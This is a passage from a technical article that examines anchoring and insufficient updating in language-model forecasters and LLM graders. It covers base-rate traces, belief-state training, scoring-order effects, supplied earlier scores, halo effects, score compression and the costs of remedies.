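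That best version raised each ratio of ratings to the power of 0.35, which greatly weakens it. Without such a discount, the rule counts the same information more than once when search results overlap. In the example above, the discount would reduce a factor of four to about 1.6 and the forecast from 31% to 15%, so a forecaster who stopped at 18% would have moved slightly too far. The 0.35 is not a general constant, since Murphy chose it on the same 80 questions and the ratings were crude. But the example shows that a small update can be the right response to evidence that looks strong.

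One of Murphy's traces shows how hard it is to recognise under-reaction by reading. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. The model's estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after it noted that attempts to rename places usually fail, with a base rate below 1%. The estimate rose to 65% when the model found that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. It stayed there for seven steps, and the model then submitted 28%, reasoning that sites with static maps take years to update.

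The low base rate plainly did not keep this forecast low. The long run of identical figures is weak evidence of slow updating, because most of the searches in that period were inconclusive and gave the model little reason to change its forecast. The last drop is better evidence. No new search result prompted it, and the model already had signs that the maps were static, so it could have lowered its forecast earlier.

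### Beliefs recorded during research

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) make the carried probability even more prominent in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. Their model decides when to close a line of research and then writes a belief state. The system deletes the raw search results and restarts the model with only the question and that belief state.

They trained two versions of a 35-billion-parameter model, DeepForecaster-PPO and DeepForecaster-GRPO, named after two reinforcement learning methods. Another language model, without access to the outcomes, graded each stretch of research on the quality of its searching and reasoning. The model being trained lost marks for unsupported changes in probability, but could earn full marks for keeping its forecast when it had found nothing relevant. This should discourage baseless revisions, but it could also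 teach excessive caution if the grading model underrates evidence.

On 229 ForecastBench questions, the PPO version's mean Brier score fell from 0.200 at the first recorded belief state to 0.160 at the last. The GRPO version's score rose slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183, although its average confidence increased from 69.8% to 74.9%. The model writes the first belief state after an initial round of research, so it is not a base rate.

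The PPO version's forecasts clearly improved, but this doesn't show that its updates were large enough. If the right probability is *p*, the expected Brier score of a forecast *f* is

*p* × (1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

In the example where the right answer is 31%, a forecaster who stays at the base rate of 10% has an expected score of 0.256. Stopping at 18% gives 0.229, and moving all the way to 31% gives 0.213. Stopping at 18% therefore covers less than two fifths of the distance but achieves more than three fifths of the possible improvement. Overshooting to 44% gives about the same improvement. A fall in the score from 0.200 to 0.160 could therefore come from updates that were too small, too large or a mix of both.

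Chai and colleagues could run a better test, because they have both the recorded probabilities and the outcomes. If updates are generally too small, events whose forecast probability rose during the research will happen more often than the final forecasts imply, and events whose probability fell will happen less often. Even if the updates were clearly too small, this test wouldn't show whether the written probability caused the problem or the model would have underrated the same evidence anyway.

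### Room for improvement

How much a forecast improves also depends on how good the first forecast was. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold, each with four levels of evidence from none to a full briefing. At each level, they recorded the probability that a model gave to the outcome that eventually occurred. They fitted a straight line to the four probabilities, and its slope shows how much the model gained per level.

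If this probability never falls from one level to the next, the slope can't exceed

0.4 × (1 − first probability)

A model that first gives the right outcome a 90% probability can gain at most 0.04 per level, while one that starts at 50% can gain up to 0.20. Ranking models by improvement would therefore penalize them for a good first forecast. Jenkins and Cardei recommend taking the first forecast into account. When they did, the link between progress by the third level and the accuracy of the final forecast became about three times as strong.

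The same caution applies to DeepForecaster. Its GRPO version started with a better score than its PPO version, so it had less room to improve, but that can't explain why the GRPO version's score got worse.

Jenkins and Cardei also found that the way researchers prepare the evidence can make models look more or less responsive. When the language model that wrote the briefings knew the outcome, the average probability on the right answer rose from 0.52 to 0.69. When it did not know, the average rose only to 0.57, on the same questions and with the same seven models. The second set of briefings may have contained weaker evidence. If so, the small update was correct, and judging it against the larger one would wrongly suggest that the models under-reacted.

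### A model's own probability and a market price

Two of the traces that Chai and colleagues describe contain very large revisions. One question was whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a particular week. The model found a report of a higher price and put the probability at 98%. It then learned that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 58%, 47% and finally 45%. The price did not reach $188 in the period that counted. The other question was whether a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun". The model began at 4% because the word is rare. It moved to 94% and then 95% after discovering that a central character was half leprechaun, and a character did say the word.

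Models can evidently abandon a first probability. But in both cases the model had also seen a market price that favoured the other answer, and in the second case it wrote that it used the price. The revisions could reflect the facts it found, the price, or both.

A market price is a supplied anchor, and usually a well-informed one. On 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the prices had a Brier score of 0.134, while the best model that Chai and colleagues tested scored 0.147 (lower is better). A forecast that stays near the price may therefore be giving good information its proper weight, so it provides little evidence about self-generated anchors. A model that replaces its own figure with the price also hasn't shown that it can update properly on evidence. To study how a model's own first probability influences its forecast, researchers would have to keep prices out of both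 the prompt and the search results.

### Reading a trace that opens with a base rate

Suppose a forecasting team reads a trace that starts with a base rate of 10%, discusses several pieces of evidence and ends at 18%. The team can check whether 10% is the right frequency and whether the past events resemble the one being forecast. It can also divide the final odds by the starting odds, which gives about two, and ask whether the evidence in the trace is that weak. If the team thinks a factor of four is more reasonable, it should raise the forecast to about 31%, regardless of why the model stopped at 18%.

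The team can't infer that the model started from 10%. It may have had an unwritten guess near 18% and chosen a comparison group that made 18% look like a modest adjustment. The closeness of the two figures doesn't show that the model anchored on 10% either, since weak or repetitive evidence would also lead to a small adjustment.

With access to the full trace, the team could change the base rate and let the model continue, but it would have to interpret the result differently from that of a wheel-of-fortune test. If the evidence multiplies the odds by four, a base rate of 5% should lead to a forecast of 17%, and one of 20% should lead to 50%. An anchoring index computed on log odds would then be exactly 1. That value would indicate extreme bias if the starting number were arbitrary, but it is correct for a base rate that the model has no reason to doubt.

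Changing the evidence is therefore more informative than changing the base rate. If the team keeps the 10% base rate and makes the evidence twice as strong, the odds should double, which would raise a 31% forecast to 47%. A smaller rise would show under-reaction. The team could then repeat the comparison using traces with the same evidence but no opening probability. If the model under-reacts just as much in those traces, the written base rate is not the cause.

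## Scoring and grading with earlier scores in view

When a language model grades an essay, its scores often measure different things, unlike a forecaster's first and last probabilities, which concern the same event. If the model is asked to score argument, structure and grammar in one reply, it writes the grammar score with the other two already in the text. A high argument score is no reason for a high grammar score, because the model can look at the grammar directly.

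A grading model may also keep a running count of the errors it lists. Its total should match the last number on the list, so the count is an input. If the model writes a draft score and gives its reasons before settling on a final score, the draft is a provisional estimate, like "perhaps 9 tonnes".

### Several scores in one reply

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reports the early result closest to a self-generated anchor. The experiment used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that experts had rated for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. GPT-4 scored all four qualities from 1 to 10, in that order, in one reply. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores.

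GPT-4's second score therefore nearly repeated its first. This could be anchoring, but a single opinion of the summary could also have produced both scores. The human correlation may be low partly because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, which left little variation to correlate.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed where coherence appeared among the four qualities and compared GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores with the experts'. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the summaries identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

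| Position of coherence | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| First | 0.400 |
| Second | 0.391 |
| Third | 0.359 |
| Fourth | 0.368 |

Agreement was lower when the model scored coherence later, although it rose slightly between the third and fourth positions. Differences this small are hard to judge without margins of error. Stureborg and colleagues attribute the fall to anchoring on the earlier scores. That is plausible, but lower agreement doesn't show that the coherence scores moved towards the earlier ones. Agreement would also fall if the model's later scores were noisier.

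Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for the SummEval summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, ran a similar order test on six newer open-weight models from the gpt-oss, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The models scored summaries on four qualities and short stories on six. The prompt forbade explanations, so each reply contained only scores. Each quality appeared equally often in each position across the orders.

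Position affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a quality's average scores in the positions where it scored highest and lowest was typically 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the texts. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries. Order therefore still affects scores in newer models, at least when they don't reason first. The researchers switched off Qwen3.5's reasoning mode and did not test recent closed models. Their test also doesn't isolate the effect of the preceding scores, because a model that became harsher as it went down the list would also produce these gaps.

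Existing data might show whether the scores themselves have an effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model graded every essay three times, each time giving five scores, one per quality, in one short reply. As with Fortuna and Bertalanič's first answers, only chance decided whether a model began with, say, 120 or 160 out of 200. Sunkavalli released all the scores, so other researchers could check whether a higher first score led to a higher second one for the same essay. A provisional estimate may deserve some weight in a later estimate of the same quantity, but a chance rise in one quality's score deserves none in another's, so any anchoring index above 0 would indicate bias.

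### How order can change a pass into a fail

Suppose an essay deserves 8 out of 10 for argument and 4 for grammar, and needs a total of 12 to pass. A model that scores each quality accurately in a separate request gives it 12. Now suppose the model gives both scores in one reply, and the second score moves a quarter of the way towards the first.

- Argument first: the model gives 8 for argument, then 4 + 0.25 × (8 − 4) = 5 for grammar. The total is 13, and the essay passes.
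- Grammar first: the model gives 4 for grammar, then 8 − 0.25 × (8 − 4) = 7 for argument. The total is 11, and the essay fails.

The second score is wrong by one point in each case, or 11% of the range from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues typically found gaps of 5% to 13% of their range, so the example is not extreme.

Averaging the scores from the two orders brings the total back to 12, but the averages are 7.5 for argument and 4.5 for grammar, so the student would still get a distorted picture of what to improve.

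Order can change the result only for essays near the pass mark, but the choice of model can matter much more. In Sunkavalli's study, the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed when one inexpensive model graded them.

### When the earlier score comes from someone else

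Many automated systems show a grader the result of a previous evaluation, which makes that result a supplied anchor. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 fixed texts, scored from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, but the prompt presented it as genuine.

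This information lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Earlier evaluations can also raise scores. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), feedback from a previous judge raised scores in every configuration of several models that choose between fixed answers.

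#### A threshold-like response

On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 responded to the presence of an earlier score but hardly at all to its value. Without an earlier score, the probability that its own score began with a 5 was 0.926. With one, that probability fell to 0 and the probability of a 4 rose to 1.000. It made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response.

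High and low earlier scores had the same effect, so an anchoring index based on these first digits would be close to 0, even though the average score fell by 0.64 points. The model may be responding to a previous grader's rejection of the text, which any score below 4 would imply. The model's own score for a different quality would not imply such a rejection.

The pattern varies by task and model. On a summarization task, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, an ordinary anchoring index of 0.27. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the threshold-like response, and two larger Llama models showed almost no response on the task.

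#### Wrong labels and possible remedies

The same researchers had GPT-4.1 recheck 441 decisions from a commercial system that sorts messages into three categories by whether they comply with the rules. According to human labels, 222 of the decisions were wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it could not see the system's label and 25 when it could, so showing the label reduced corrections by 48%.

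The researchers planted a wrong label for the other 219 messages, which the system had got right. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label in view, and it switched to the planted label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%). Because the labels are categories, the switches can't show partial adjustment.

The researchers tried two remedies, both only on GPT-4.1. In one prompt they required step-by-step analysis before the score, and in the other they told the model to disregard earlier scores and revision details.

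| Prompt | Change in score on one summarization task | Change per extra point of earlier score | Change in accuracy on the 219 messages | Correct judgments switched to the planted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.43 | +0.27 | −7.8 points | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step analysis | −0.63 | +0.51 | −5.5 points | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | −0.46 | −0.01 | 0.0 points | 7 of 163 |

On the summarization task, the warning removed the influence of the earlier score's value but not the overall fall. On the messages, it removed the average loss of accuracy, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to +4.6 points. Step-by-step analysis made the fall on the summarization task larger and had no clear benefit on the messages. It also used 18% more tokens than the plain prompt, while the warning used 6% more. It is unknown whether either remedy would help the other seven models. Leaving the earlier score out of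 the prompt is safest whenever the grader doesn't need it.

### Counting errors towards a stated total

In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to list the errors in each of 123 short passages and then give the total. A human annotator had found three to seven errors in each passage. Some prompts included an error count exactly two above the true number, and others included one two below it.

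In two GPT models and two Claude models, this difference of four errors moved the reported total by 3.28 to 3.74, which is an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. In two Gemini models, it moved the total by only 0.14 to 0.21. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one of them when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, it listed the same error and invented five more.

The high index could come from following instructions rather than anchoring, and Yang notes that the experiment can't separate the two. Telling a model that a text has exactly six errors and asking it to find them is close to telling it to list six. The Gemini models weren't necessarily less affected by the number, since they reported too few errors regardless of the prompt.

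Supplying the correct count also made the models look better than they were. On a scale from 0 to 1, it raised a score based only on the count by an average of 0.22, but a score for correcting the right errors by only 0.04.

None of this shows that a running count influences a model's search for errors. To test that, a researcher could stop the list after the third error, change that error's number from 3 to 5, and let the model continue. If the model then listed fewer additional errors than it did with the original number, that would suggest it was working towards an expected total. A higher final total would not be evidence of this, because the change itself adds two to the count.

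### Correlated qualities and a habit of avoiding extremes

Scores for different qualities can be close together without any anchoring. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so argument and grammar scores should correlate across essays. A grader may let a general impression affect every score, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. It may also avoid the ends of the scale, a form of central compression.

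For the essay that deserves 8 for argument and 4 for grammar, these explanations predict different results. Each cell gives the argument score first.

| Influence on the scores | Argument scored first | Grammar scored first | Separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, even if the qualities correlate across essays | 8 and 4 | 8 and 4 | 8 and 4 |
| The first score pulls the second | 8 and 5 | 7 and 4 | 8 and 4 |
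| A general impression affects both | 7 and 5 | 7 and 5 | 7 and 5 |
| The model avoids the ends of the scale | 7 and 5 | 7 and 5 | 7 and 5 |

Changing the scoring order separates anchoring from the other explanations. A researcher could tell a halo effect from avoidance of extremes by using an essay that deserves 9 for both qualities. A halo effect would leave both scores at 9, while avoidance of extremes would lower them.

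#### How much remains in separate requests

An essay's qualities really are strongly correlated. In one of Sunkavalli's essay collections, trained human raters' scores for different qualities correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. To measure the halo effect, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the scale's difficulty, and then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores.

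The median leftover correlation was 0.31 when six inexpensive models gave all their scores in one reply, and 0.16 when they scored each quality in a separate request. Earlier scores can't have caused the roughly half that remained, because the models couldn't see them in separate requests. Anchoring could explain the other half, but so could considering all the qualities at once. The models were not clearly worse than people. On the same essays, none had a higher leftover correlation than the more affected of two trained human raters.

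A model may already have a general impression that affects all its scores before it writes any of them. In *Inside the Scorer* (2026), researchers adjusted the internal activity associated with one quality in 25 base models. This generally moved the whole score, not just the part that concerned that quality. The researchers could not tell whether the effect came from the models themselves or from a halo effect in the human ratings they used.

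#### Compression without an earlier score

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can avoid extreme scores with none of its own earlier scores in view. The models scored clock drawings one at a time from 0 to 5, as clinicians do when screening for cognitive impairment. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved 5. Models from the Gemini and Claude families showed the same pattern.

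Including thirty scored examples in the prompt partly fixed the problem. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0.

Squeezing scores towards the middle could look like insufficient adjustment, as it could with estimates of quantities. For example, a model might give a 3 for one quality and then a 4 for another that deserved a 5. But this compression can't explain GPT-4's correlation of 0.979, because it doesn't make scores for two qualities rise and fall together.

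Not every grader compresses every scale. Sunkavalli found strong compression on two of four sets of English essays, none on another and the reverse on the last. On SummEval, the median expert score for fluency was 5, the top score, for 86% of summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that Gemma 3 matched the expert score on 13% of summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%. When the models differed from the experts, they usually scored lower. They may avoid the top score, or they may grade more harshly in general.

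### What the remedies cost and gain

Scoring each criterion in a separate request prevents one score from influencing another, but it doesn't reliably make scores more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared this method with scoring the whole rubric in one request. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human judgments. The two methods gave different verdicts in 24%, 12% and 23% of cases, respectively. Repeating the same whole-rubric request changed only 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts, so scoring the criteria together affected the results. But accuracy differed reliably in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and each method did better in two. Separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek.

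Shuffling the order adds little work if a grader scores each text once, but a single random order only makes the error unpredictable. The grader has to score the same text in several orders to cancel it. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores from 8 or 12 different orders and compared the result with the same number of repetitions of one order. Varying the order raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.006 to 0.090, and the gain was reliable in 6 of 12 cases. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Part of the gain may have come from averaging alone, because the models ran at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so the repetitions of one order had little variation to average out.

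Asking a model for its reasons before its scores could help show where an influence enters. If the model first writes its reasons for every quality, a researcher can keep those reasons fixed and change only the order of the scores. Any difference in the scores then comes from the scoring step. If the scores stay the same but the model criticizes the grammar more mildly than when it considers grammar alone, the influence entered earlier, while the model was writing its reasons.

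Giving reasons before the score generally did not improve accuracy in these studies. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model that scored short texts agreed better with human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation. Scoring first also cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10, because the researchers no longer needed the explanation. Stureborg and colleagues found that one score-first answer from GPT-3.5-Turbo did better than the best average of several reason-first answers.

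The models in these comparisons gave only one score for each quality, so the comparisons don't test whether a draft score pulls the final one toward it. A direct test would follow Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on changes of mind. The model would write a draft score and its reasons, then give a final score with the draft score either visible or replaced by "xx". The reasons would have to omit the number and any phrase such as "nearly full marks", or the model could infer the draft score from them.
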